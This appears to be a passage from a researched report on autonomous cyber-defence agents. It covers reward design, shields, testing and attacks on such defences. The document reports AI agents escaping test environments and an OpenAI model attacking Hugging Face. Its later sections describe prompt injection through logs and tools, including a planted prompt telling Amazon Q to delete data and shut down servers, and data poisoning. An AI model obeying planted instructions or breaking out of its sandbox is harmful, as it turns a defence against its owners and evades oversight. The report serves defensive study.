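The language models lost heavily, but the test favoured KEEP. It had trained on the competition's scoring, which the researchers withheld from the language models to make the test more realistic. The researchers also warned the language models in their instructions that restoring a computer would interrupt users. A model in a related trial avoided restoring almost entirely, perhaps because of that warning. Against an attacker that focused on disruption, the GPT-4o-mini team did worse than no defence at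 all. Each set-up ran for only two episodes, and current models are far more capable, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how a team built today would do.

A language model's slower responses may matter little during an attack. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* reports that a small security model took about 3.69 seconds per response, while a trained PPO agent took milliseconds. In Microsoft's QNET case, isolating one computer took 128 seconds from the first detection, so a few more seconds would have made little difference. The delay matters much more in training, where 2.5 million turns at 3.69 seconds each would take 107 days. The study therefore used the language model to guide a PPO agent while it trained, which sped up the agent's learning and improved its early performance.

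Five agents that consult a language model on every turn make 2,500 requests in one CAGE 4 episode, most of them when little is happening. Calling the model only after an alert would take far fewer requests, but the agents would then depend on the detector.

Small changes in wording can also change a language model's behaviour. Castro and colleagues compared plain instructions with a version that included examples and told the model it was a cybersecurity expert. With the second version, GPT-4o-mini's average score fell from −2,888 to −3,810, while o1-mini's rose from −3,891 to −3,022. Some of this may be chance, but a prompt tuned for one model may not suit its replacement. That is a concern for US Cyber Command, which wants to swap models freely.

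*COHORT* (2026), a newer experiment by Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, gave language models more time and a more realistic network. The researchers built copies of company networks that ran the real software of commercial firewalls, switches and routers. They staged an attack, and a team of agents running GPT-5.4 mini then proposed a defence, wrote the device commands and criticised the result. The researchers repeated the same attack to see whether the defence worked.

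Of the defences proposed by the team of agents, 46.7% hindered the attack and kept the network connected, compared with 10.7% for a single agent with the same model and tools. About three-quarters of the improvement came from dividing the work into specialist roles, and the rest came from repeated criticism. The experiment did not include a reinforcement-learning agent, so it doesn't show which of the two approaches is better.

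A success rate below half is useful if the agents can first test each proposal on a copy of the network, but it would be alarming on a live network. The connection test also checked only whether computers could reach each other and a website, so a defence could pass it and still stop the airfield's fuel requests.

### The Army Cyber Institute's objections

US Army researchers doubt that defensive agents are ready. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a paper from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) argue that defence faces more fundamental technical barriers than attack. Their reasons are that most trained agents have a fixed set of observations and actions, that the agents' decisions are hard to interpret, and that simulators differ from real networks. The paper is mainly about agents driven by language models, but these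 objections largely concern reinforcement learning.

Its account of attack has become outdated faster. Dotterrer and colleagues base their claim that agents struggle to sustain operations with several stages partly on a test of such operations in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex scored zero. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, and leading AI companies have disclosed that their agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. They also write elsewhere in the paper that the best models are increasingly effective at attacking networks of several computers without special tools. Defenders should therefore not count on attacking agents failing partway through an operation.

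**Fixed observations and actions.** An ordinary trained agent has an input for each computer's alerts and an output for each action on each computer. If the network gains a computer, the agent has no inputs or outputs for it and needs retraining. Dotterrer and colleagues call this a fundamental barrier because military networks change constantly.

Dudman and Bull's agent turns the network into a graph and condenses it into 70 numbers, however many computers there are. It then chooses from five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and a separate program finds the computer that fits the description. A single agent reused in all five parts of the CAGE 4 network averaged −2,048, better than the −2,825 averaged by ordinary PPO agents. Separate agents of the same design performed about as well as the ordinary ones. Both versions of the design took action on only 6–7% of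 turns, compared with about a third for the ordinary agents.

This shows that one agent can defend parts of different sizes, but it had trained on those parts. Other British experiments tested agents on networks they had not trained on. In one, agents trained on more network layouts did better on 20 new layouts. In another, agents trained on nine computers won 93.5% of games on a different nine-computer network and, in early results, 88.4% on a network of 50. So agents may no longer need retraining every time the layout changes, at least in simulation.

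Flexibility came with weaker performance in Dudman and Bull's test. KEEP's score of −191 was far better than their agent's, although KEEP's designers had built it for the competition. When two computers looked equally compromised, the program that chose the target took the first on its list, because the simulator gave it no information about their importance.

New actions are a harder problem for trained agents. A language model can use a new action as soon as someone describes it, but it may misinterpret the description or make up a missing one. When Castro and colleagues left out the definition of "remove", their model interpreted it as disconnecting a computer, but the action deleted malicious processes.

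**Opaque decisions.** A trained policy is a large set of numbers, so its decisions are hard to interpret. Dotterrer and colleagues argue that operators cannot judge whether to intervene if they don't understand why an agent acted. General actions help a little, since "re-image the most compromised host" describes what the agent was trying to do. In the British programme, Cambridge Consultants trained a second neural network to explain the agent's decisions, and Frazer-Nash reports that this caused no loss of performance.

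Language models give reasons in ordinary sentences, and many of the reasons Castro and colleagues collected were sensible. For example, the model removed suspicious software as a precaution after another agent warned of an attack. But it sometimes misread which agent had sent a warning or changed the meaning of an action. An officer could catch a mistake about the sender by checking the message log. It would be harder to tell whether a plausible reason had led to the action.

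The objection that simulations differ from real networks has held up best, though Dotterrer and colleagues overstate part of it. They write that simulators assume complete information about the network. This is true of Yawning Titan as Bates and colleagues used it, but in CAGE 4 each agent has only a partial view and receives false alerts. Dotterrer and colleagues also complain that agents relearn what existing security tools already do, but Dudman and Bull's agent starts from the alerts that an intrusion detector would supply, much as IRON is meant to do.

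The simulated attackers are a bigger problem. They mostly follow scripts and take turns with the defender, and results from Rice and colleagues and Bates and colleagues show how much the defender's performance can fall when either condition changes. Even *COHORT*, which used real device software, replayed a fixed attack that could not adapt to the new defence.

British teams moved some agents closer to real equipment. One agent, designed to give "cyber first aid", ran on a test network of sensors, servers and a small robot during a real attack. It blocked specific connections at machine speed, and the researchers judged its actions comparable to a human defender's. Frazer-Nash later reported that the agent was successfully integrated with a Dstl drone system in its first field trials. Another team was working to install its agents on a close replica of a Royal Navy ship's control system.

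These trials show that agents can receive data from real equipment and send commands that work. Measuring how often they would act on the wrong system would take much longer, because weeks of ordinary activity, software updates and exercises may pass between real intrusions.

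## What training and testing keep an agent from acting on the wrong target?

An agent can score very well while doing a lot of harm. If it loses points for intrusions but not for disrupting users, its best strategy is to disconnect everyone, because an intruder can't take over a computer that is offline.

### How a reward goes wrong

Suppose a simulated office has 20 computers, an episode lasts 100 turns, and the agent loses one point per turn for each computer the intruder controls. It could follow one of three strategies:

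- If it only watches, the intruder controls an average of 10 computers.
- If it isolates suspicious computers, the intruder controls an average of one, and one more is offline.
- If it isolates all 20 computers at the start, the intruder controls none, and nobody can work.

The table shows the total score for each strategy as the designers raise the price of having one computer offline for one turn.

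| Price per offline computer | Watch | Isolate suspicious computers | Isolate everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1,000 | −100 | 0 |
| 0.02 | −1,000 | −102 | −40 |
| 0.2 | −1,000 | −120 | −400 |
| 10 | −1,000 | −1,100 | −20,000 |

With no penalty, or a very low one, training favours shutting the office down. At 0.2 it favours the targeted response, and at 10 it favours letting the intruder move freely. Any penalty between about 0.05 and 9 would lead to the targeted response in this example, but a defender on a real network has far more than three strategies to choose from, so the right penalty is harder to find.

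A single price also treats a clerk's laptop and the airfield's fuel relay alike, so critical computers need their own, higher prices.

Designers sometimes leave users out of an agent's reward for practical reasons. In CAGE 4, the simulated military network with five defending agents, Dudman and Bull replaced the shared score during training because their agents needed more specific feedback. The new reward counted the attacker's footholds and the health of services, but did not directly measure whether users could reach those services. The agents rarely acted, so they did not learn to shut everything down, but the reward did little to discourage them from cutting a user off from a working service.

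Penalising disruption to users in the reward may not be enough either. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, trained several kinds of agent on CAGE 4's own reward, which includes such a penalty. Every kind trained on that reward alone exceeded Silva's budget of 50 restores (wiping and rebuilding a computer) in every episode, with averages of 311 to 430. A restore takes five turns, so if the simulator carried out every order, the five agents spent on average between 62% and 86% of their time on restores.

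### Letting a budget set the price

Instead of guessing a price, designers can set a limit and let training find the price that keeps the agent within it. Silva's program adjusts the price after each batch of episodes:

new price = old price + 0.01 × (average restores − 50), but never below zero

The penalty rises by 3.05 if the agents average 355 restores and falls by 0.1 if they later average 40. Silva set similar limits of 10 for restores with no visible alert and 20 for firewall changes.

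In the simulator, the budgets cut the average number of restores from 355.4 to 15.5, and the share of episodes over the restore budget from 100% to 0.3%, over three training runs with 200 test episodes each. A version that also tracked the attacker's behaviour and predicted the effects of each action averaged 48.2 restores and went over budget in 13.8% of episodes. Because an average just under the limit of 50 still leaves many episodes above it, a commander who never wants to exceed that limit needs an agent that averages far fewer restores.

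An agent that never restored anything would stay within budget, so staying within budget does not prove that the defence is good. The budget also counts the flight server as one restore, the same as a laptop. It limits how much the agent disrupts but does not steer it away from the wrong target.

### Forbidding actions outright

For some targets, designers may want to forbid an action outright rather than let the agent weigh its harms and benefits. A *shield* is a program that sits between the agent and the network and blocks forbidden actions. The simplest shield is a list of rules, such as "never isolate a directory server".

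A list can't prevent harm that builds up over several moves, so some shields look ahead. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, calculate a table of permitted actions before the agent starts work. Suppose two servers can relay the airfield's fuel requests, and the rule is that at least one must always be running. The calculation works backwards:

1. Mark every situation in which both servers are down.
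2. Mark any situation in which the attacker, moving next, could reach a marked one. An example is when the agent has isolated one server and the intruder controls the other.
3. Mark any situation in which the defender moves next and every available action leads to a marked one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing new to mark.

The shield then blocks every action that leads to a marked situation. The agent cannot isolate one server while the intruder controls the other, so it must clean that other server first. If the starting situation is marked, no agent can guarantee that the rule will hold, and the designers must change the network, perhaps by adding a third server.

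This is a much stronger guarantee than a penalty, but it covers only the rule. Hsain and Almuhammadi analysed a small network and four variations, and all five passed. When they then tested the networks against an adaptive attacker, 22.7% of computers stayed clean in one variation and 80.7% in another, although the two had nearly identical structural measurements.

The guarantee also depends on the model of the network. The method assumes that the two sides take turns, that the defender sees the exact state of every computer, and that each action has one certain outcome. On a real network, the software might wrongly classify the second server as clean and allow the agent to isolate the first. A network that fails the test can also pass if the model assumes a weaker attacker, even though the network is no safer.

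Shields can also be active during training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared agents with and without a shield in a simple grid world where they had to avoid lava. The unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training. However, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that a shielded agent never experiences some situations and may become too cautious. The survey suggests starting with a shield and gradually lifting it as the agent becomes safer. In a military network, it would be wiser to keep the shield on for the few servers where even one mistake would be unacceptable.

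Silva's system includes a cruder shield that blocks restores once the agents have used up their budget. This limits disruption, but the agents would be unable to restore anything if a real intruder appeared after that point.

### Looking at the worst cases

An agent that does little harm on average can still cause rare disasters. Suppose one agent does 10 units of harm in every episode, while another does 5 units in 99% of episodes and 300 in the remaining 1%. The second agent has the lower average, at about 8 units. But in the worst 5% of episodes it averages 64 units, compared with 10 for the first. Statisticians call this average over the worst cases the conditional value at risk.

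Bates and colleagues found the same reversal on CAGE 2. Agents rewarded for a clean network did better on average, but in the worst 5% of results they left 3.11 computers compromised, compared with 2.02 for agents trained on the standard reward.

Bates and colleagues used the worst cases only to evaluate their agents, but designers can also use those cases in training. Silva's more elaborate system adds a term based on the worst-scoring episode in each batch of eight. This term can only help with failures that occur during training. A failure that happens once in 1,000 episodes would appear in about one batch in 125, so designers may need to start some episodes in dangerous situations, such as the night before a deployment.

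### Learning from people's corrections

A person can sometimes recognise a bad action without being able to write a rule against it. The safe-learning survey describes one approach in which a person watches the agent during training and cancels dangerous actions. The agent loses points for each cancelled action and gradually learns to avoid such actions.

Checking every action an agent takes in training would take too long. At ten seconds per turn, a person would need about 6,900 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, to review the 2.5 million turns that Bates and colleagues used to train one agent.

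*Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) used much less advice, although the adviser was a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The program collected recent situations in which the attacker had just taken over another computer. At long intervals, it sent the language model up to 20 of them and asked how to respond. The agent then earned a small bonus, at most 0.01 points, whenever its action matched the advice. The language model was not used after training.

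On CAGE 2, the advised agents averaged −17.9 against an attacker that headed straight for the key server, compared with −21.5 for ordinary agents. Against a wandering attacker, they averaged −28.6, compared with −30.4. The gains are modest, and each evaluation covered only 20 episodes. The more useful finding may be that the method needed little advice. Based on the published settings, a full training run involved only about 13 requests, which a human expert could answer in a few days.

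A human expert might also give better advice about disruption. When the model's latest advice did not cover a newly compromised computer, the program gave the full bonus for restoring it. An officer who knew that flights depended on that computer would object.

### Steering an agent after training

Priorities can change quickly, and retraining an agent for each change may take too long. An alternative is to redirect a trained agent while it is working. In *Enhancing Cloud Network Resilience via a Robust LLM-Empowered Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2026), an expert instructed a language-model agent to prioritise the core servers. The share of core servers that stayed healthy rose from 84.83% to 91.07%, and the share across the whole network barely changed.

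Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, developed a method for agents that can't read instructions. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded the work, which appeared in October 2026. The method combines two sets of probabilities. One comes from the trained agent. The other comes from a simple formula that favours actions serving a goal the operator has chosen: confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) or availability (keeping services running). The combined probability of each action is:

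(1 − *α*) × trained agent's probability + *α* × formula's probability

Suppose the trained agent gives a 5% probability to cleaning the database server, and the formula gives 85%. If *α* is 0.5, the combined probability is 45%. Operators can change *α* at any time without retraining the agent.

In the adaptive version, the software sets *α* automatically. It gives the trained agent full control (*α* = 0) until an attack affects a server that matters to the chosen goal, then switches control to the formula (*α* = 1) until the server has recovered.

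The researchers tested the method on a modified CAGE 2 network with 16 computers, including a login server, a database server and a web server that they labelled critical. They also built versions with 31, 46 and 61 computers. The normal score did not account for the critical servers, so it gave an ordinary agent no incentive to protect them. For each set-up, the researchers trained five agents and ran 100 test episodes.

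These results are for the availability goal against an attacker that wandered the network looking for critical servers. "Damage" is a weighted measure of successful attacks on those servers, and lower is better. Episodes were longer on the larger network, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Defence | Score, 16 computers | Damage | Score, 61 computers | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
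| Only watch | −3,199 | 0.61 | −9,248 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary trained agent | −588 | 0.61 | −2,358 | 0.61 |
| Agent trained with a bonus for protecting critical servers | −1,146 | 0.01 | −2,938 | 0.61 |
| Fixed mix (*α* = 0.5) | −1,947 | 0.15 | −17,833 | 0.14 |
| Adaptive switch | −1,842 | 0.08 | −17,074 | 0.08 |

Adding a bonus during training gave the best protection on the small network, with a smaller trade-off than steering. On the largest network, that training failed completely, while the adaptive switch, which needs no retraining, still protected the critical servers.

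But with 61 computers, the steered agent scored far worse on the rest of the network than a defender that only watched. The same happened with 46 computers (−11,206 against −8,343). This may be because an attacker who keeps losing the critical servers spends more time on computers that count towards the score. Mujtaba and colleagues say the method preserves core defence performance, which doesn't fit these results.

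Results were better in other tests. With the confidentiality goal, the adaptive agent scored −4,332 on the largest network, much better than watching. Against an attacker that went straight for the critical servers, steering for availability cut the damage from 0.69 to 0.14 and lowered the score only from −1,015 to −1,318. An operator would therefore need to know something about the attacker to decide whether steering is worthwhile.

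The switch also reacts late, because it changes control only after an attack has affected a critical server, and the agent learns of the effect one turn later. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest switching control when early warning signs appear, although that would probably cause more false alarms.

A bigger limitation for preventing unintended engagements is that the damage measure includes only damage the attacker causes. If the agent takes the web server offline to restore it, users lose the service as they would in an attack, but the damage figure doesn't change. An agent that scores well on "availability" here could still interrupt the services it is protecting.

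### What a test has to include

In November 2025, 25 specialists from universities, companies and governments met online to discuss how to build better training and test environments for these agents. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, turned their advice into guidelines. Applied to the supply office, the guidelines suggest tests like these:

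| What to vary | Example | Mistake it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activity | Clerks work all night before a deployment | The agent isolates busy staff |
| The network | Engineers add a server that was not there in training | The agent treats the server as hostile |
| The attacker | An intruder waits for weeks, then moves twice in quick succession | The agent panics and cuts off the whole office |
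| Sensors | One clock runs ten minutes slow, and some logs arrive late | The agent blames the wrong computer |
| Timing | Isolation takes a minute instead of a second | The agent assumes it failed and isolates more computers |

Realistic simulated users matter most for keeping an agent from acting on the wrong target. Hicks and colleagues recommend basing these users on real logs where possible and including harmless but unusual behaviour that could be mistaken for an attack.

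Hicks and colleagues also warn against "magic" observations, facts available in the simulator that no real sensor could report, such as a definite list of compromised computers. An agent that relies on such a list in training gets no practice at acting under uncertainty. They advise building its input from the kinds of alerts and logs that defenders really have, including their noise and delays.

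In addition to the agent's score, the test should record which computers the agent acted on, how often, and whether users could still work. Bates and colleagues add that testers should vary who moves first and train each type of agent several times.

Britain's ARCD programme developed four test environments, from simple to realistic:

- Yawning Titan is an abstract simulator for quick experiments.
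- PrimAITE simulates users and services in more detail.
- Imaginary Yak uses virtual machines and containers, which run real software in isolation.
- PalisAIDE combines virtual machines with physical equipment.

Hicks and colleagues report that attempts to train an agent in PrimAITE and move it to PalisAIDE had some success but took a lot of engineering. Starting with a simple simulator saves time, but the agent has to pass tests again at each later level, because each can reveal mistakes that didn't show up in the last.

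A final step before release is to run the agent on the live network with its commands switched off, much as Microsoft does with new detectors in audit mode. Staff can then count how often it would have isolated an uncompromised computer during normal operations. They can't see what would have happened next, because its commands are never carried out.

The test environment must itself be secure. AI companies learned this in 2026 when their agents reached outside systems, and an Army official called one of these cases a "reality check." A defensive agent needs particular care because its job involves powerful commands. Its test network should have no connection to the live network, and the agent should never receive passwords that work on the live network.

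### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose an agent acts on the wrong target in a fraction *p* of cases. The chance that it makes no such mistake in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is approximately:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. It falls slowly:

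| Trials with no mistakes | What they support |
|---|---|
| 300 | Fewer than 1 mistake in 100 |
| 3,000 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

Even 3,000 trials without a mistake may not be reassuring, because they show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At that error rate, an agent that isolates 20 computers a day would isolate the wrong one about every 50 days. Collecting 3,000 trials on a live network at 20 a day would take 150 days, and a single mistake among them would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 1 in 630.

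Most published experiments are far smaller. If an agent caused no serious outage in the 20 episodes that Martinez and colleagues used, its true outage rate could still be as high as 14%. In Mujtaba and colleagues' tests, 100 episodes without a serious outage for one agent would support only the claim that its rate is below 3%. Experiments of this size can compare training methods, but they can't show that an agent is safe to release.

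The trials must also be independent. Suppose testers run 100 episodes on each of 30 network layouts, 3,000 in all. If the agent's mistakes depend mainly on the layout, those episodes amount to only about 30 independent trials, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 0.1%. Testers would learn more from new layouts and new kinds of activity than from further repeats.

The count also starts again whenever developers retrain the agent, as Task Force Lexington does after mistakes. This is a strong argument for shields on the most important servers, because a shield blocks forbidden commands regardless of the agent's error rate. Testers still have to check that the shield works, but a short list of forbidden commands is much easier to check than a neural network.

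### Testing teams of agents

Agents that behave well alone may behave worse together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single language-model agents with teams running the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose which to favour.

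Each team had a manager and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7, but only about one point with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result for one agent, or for a team on one task, therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team will do on another task.

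The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. The link was weaker in the news task. The researchers also relied on another language model to identify the behaviours in the agents' transcripts.

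Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped in some cases. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to fix problems anywhere in the system. This brought teams close to the single agent's results in most cases, but the news team with Claude Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind.

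The experiments used only Claude models and included no network defence, but a team of defensive agents could easily have the same problem. One agent might investigate the clerk's login, another isolate the file server, and a third update the firewall. All three could do their jobs correctly while the airfield's fuel requests stopped, because none was assigned to check those requests. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this, so testers would have to run the whole team and check whether the airfield could still order fuel.

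A safety lead for such a team would need different powers from the one in the experiment, because an agent that can change any system can also break it. A safer design would let the lead check the mission's services and pause or reverse the other agents' actions, but not start new ones. Wrongly pausing the response to a real intruder can also do harm, so the lead needs as much testing as the agents it oversees.

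## Can an attacker turn an automated defence against its owner?

An automated defence acts on data, some of which intruders can write. An intruder chooses which username to try, which file to open and which address to contact, and the network logs each choice. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that designers should assume an adversary's words will appear in the logs. Decoys increase the defence's exposure to such text, because an intruder can write on one and expect a defender to read it.

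Attackers can turn an automated defence against its owner by corrupting the data a detector learns from, planting false evidence, or hiding instructions in text that a language model reads. They can also try to take over the agent or its tools.

### Corrupting what a detector learns

An intruder who had gone unnoticed in the supply office for months could make large night-time transfers look routine, so the theft of the shipping records would no longer stand out. This kind of attack takes time, and the attacker needs either a foothold in the network or some influence over the records used to train the defence. The defence stops detecting one kind of activity and raises no alert about the gap.

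The problem can get worse if software keeps learning from its own results. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of an agent that recommends software libraries based on how often they have worked. False reports that a safe library failed lead the agent to recommend a malicious one instead. Similarly, false reports could teach a defensive agent that isolating infected computers never works. The paper suggests checking whether one source accounts for most of the results, and whether the records received match those sent.

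Brian Hermann of DISA told MeriTalk and other reporters that when AI writes response rules, "the risk, of course, is if the AI gets poisoned somehow," because the response would then go wrong too. Before the department accredits the AI's decisions, he wants confidence that adversaries have not hijacked them.

### Provoking a harmful response

Many systems lock an account after, say, five wrong passwords, to stop people from guessing. But anyone who knows a user's username can lock that user out by deliberately typing five wrong passwords. The attacker needs no password and no flaw in the software, because the lock is working as designed.

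Locking an account delays one clerk, but isolating a server can stop everything that relies on it. An attacker needs more to trigger isolation than to trigger a lockout, usually a way to make hostile activity appear to come from the server. The attacker could then stop the airfield's fuel requests without breaking into the server that relays them. The attacker also chooses the target and the time, whereas an ordinary false alarm hits a critical server on the eve of a deployment only by chance.

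*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) calls this a self-inflicted denial of service. It warns that in industrial networks the same trick could disconnect a sensor or stop a controller.

Planted evidence also undermines confidence thresholds. Suppose 95 of every 100 alerts of one kind are real, so the software is allowed to isolate the flight server, an action that requires 80% confidence. If an attacker learns what triggers those alerts and plants 30 false ones for every 100, only 95 of 130, or 73%, are real. Isolating the server now does more harm than good on average, but the software will keep reporting 95% confidence until someone recalibrates it.

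*HunterAgent* (2026) measured how planted records affect a tool that reconstructs attacks from logs. The researchers added false network records amounting to 5% of a computer's records for the day. The share of the tool's findings that were wrong rose from 9.6% to 18.3%, while the share of real attack activity it found barely changed. An analyst could tolerate the extra false leads, but a system that isolated a computer for each finding would make about twice as many mistakes.

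### Instructions hidden in the evidence

A playbook compares or stores a username as a string of characters, whereas a language model receives it in the same stream of text as its instructions. Dotterrer and colleagues write that the model has no principled way to distinguish a command from text it should only process. Planting instructions in such text is called prompt injection.

An attacker can turn the agent against its owner by getting text into something the agent will read. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that this can work without breaking into the security centre's systems, the model or an analyst's account. The agent may then dismiss a real intrusion or carry out a harmful action for the attacker.

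Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested GPT-4o-mini as an analyst's assistant, with planted text in 120 malicious log entries per set-up. The text succeeded 26.6% of the time on average without defences and 11.8% with the strongest defence. The model was most vulnerable when writing summaries, where the most effective text distorted 96% without defences and 38% with the strongest. The model usually left the attack out or played it down and rarely called it harmless, so a check for explicit verdicts of "harmless" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

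An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the model. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models cloud logs containing planted commands, ran 160 trials on each and intercepted the commands they issued. Llama 3.3 70B issued the exact planted command in 86.2% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but it issued some other dangerous command in 19.4% of trials.

Telling the models not to carry out fixes cut Llama's rate to 30.0% and every other model's to below 2%. This is a simple way to protect an agent that only investigates, but it is no use for one that has to respond to attacks. Commercial filters from Microsoft and Google caught at most one of the 32 planted texts.

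Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) report the highest success rate across a whole study in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*. They attacked agents that diagnose and repair faults in online services. Their attacker had no special access or inside knowledge, whereas earlier researchers who steered reinforcement-learning defenders by tampering with their data assumed an attacker who had already broken in. Over 180 trials, with three test applications, two agent designs and two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), the agents chose the attacker's "repair" 90% of the time.

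The agents often added accurate details of their own to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the running software. These details would make the diagnosis more convincing to an officer asked to approve the repair.

All of these models are now old. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) reports a Google DeepMind test of newer ones. A team of attacking agents using Gemini 4 Argon had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target model resisted every attempt.

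| Model under attack | After 150 attempts | After all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are downloadable models, the kind that secret or disconnected networks often have to use. These results suggest they are much easier to manipulate than the best closed models.

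The test favoured the attacker in some ways. The attacking agents got a score after every attempt, which an outsider probing a military network would seldom get, and the researchers had switched off Google's protections outside the model. The planted tasks were also harmless, and a model may resist those less than an obviously dangerous order. But Gemini 4 Argon had resisted every scenario for 150 attempts when weaker Gemini models attacked it, so a model that scores well today may do worse as attackers get better models.

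### Taking over the agent or its tools

An attacker could also break into the computer that runs the agent, steal the agent's passwords or tamper with software it depends on. This is harder than writing a log entry, but the attacker would gain every power the agent has. The attacker could then isolate computers or open the firewall with commands that appear to come from the defence.

An attacker may find it easier to get in through the agent's tools. Many agents reach their tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software. Dotterrer and colleagues write that an attacker who controls one of these servers can alter the data the agent receives and influence what it does next. Shah cites a case in which someone slipped a prompt into the software extension of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The prompt contained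 instructions for the AI to delete stored data, shut down servers and remove user accounts.

The Army's Wayne Sok asked companies to help add agents without increasing the "attack surface", meaning all the points that an attacker can try. Sok told a conference that having vulnerable agents "roaming around" the Army's network would make matters worse, DefenseScoop reports. Sok also mentioned an incident in which an OpenAI model attacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face. Nobody had intended that attack, and Sok asked the audience to think about what adversaries could do on purpose. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) also warns that generative AI brings new risks that can expand the attack surface.

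### What the protections leave open

CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, published guidance on AI agents in May with the NSA and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. According to TinyFish, the guidance advises organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", which means planning for the agent to go wrong.

**Narrow permissions** limit what a deceived or hijacked agent can do. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against planted instructions that were adapted to each defence. Five had almost completely stopped fixed attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but only one of those five, Progent, withstood the adaptive attacks. Progent enforces permission rules outside the model, so an attacker who manipulates the model still has to get past those rules.

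*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time against Progent, and attacks designed to beat it succeeded 2.6% of the time. Without Progent, the success rate was 58% in a workplace chat application and 19% in a banking one. However, permission to take an action allows both good and bad uses of it. If the agent is allowed to isolate the file server, an attacker may still trick it into doing so at the wrong time.

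**Separating evidence from commands** keeps text in a log from being run as a command. In Koutidis and colleagues' design, the language model can only pick an action from a short list and name a target. Ordinary software then checks the target and writes the command. The attacker can still influence which action and target the model picks. The software would reject a malformed address, but the address of the airfield's fuel server is well formed and would pass the check.

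Their design also screens text before it reaches the model. The screen caught 189 of 200 hostile log entries (94.5%), compared with 25.0% for the model alone, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless lines. It raised the typical processing time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds.

Pasquini and colleagues tested a defence that replaces text supplied by outsiders with neutral labels before the agent reads it. When they reran their attacks, every one failed. The method protects only the entry points that defenders have found, and it does not help if the attacker controls one of the agent's tools. The researchers expect their attacks to work against AI-run security centres too, but the defence may work less well there because the text it removes could be evidence an investigator needs, such as the malicious command in a web request.

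**Independent confirmation** means requiring evidence from a second source, one the attacker can't alter with the same access, before taking a disruptive action. An intruder on the file server may be able to forge that server's logs but not the firewall's. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a system that cross-checks evidence before acting, but assumes that at least one source remains trustworthy. If none does, the attacker can forge both the original evidence and its confirmation. Checking also delays the response to a real intrusion, which gives the intruder more time.

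**Rate limits** restrict the damage even when the evidence is completely convincing. Suppose that at 02:00 an attacker plants false evidence against all 600 computers in a headquarters, and the software can isolate one every two seconds. Without a limit, the whole headquarters is offline by 02:20. With a limit of ten computers in any hour, no more than 40 are offline if the staff notice at 06:00. The bound is:

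worst-case harm = limit per hour × hours until someone notices × harm per action

The total harm would be 40 units if all 40 computers were laptops, at one unit each, but 8,000 if they were servers as important as the flight server, at 200 units each. A better limit would count harm instead of computers. With a limit of ten units an hour, the software could isolate ten laptops an hour, but isolating the flight server would always need a person. The total harm would then be at most 40 units, provided the estimates of harm were right.

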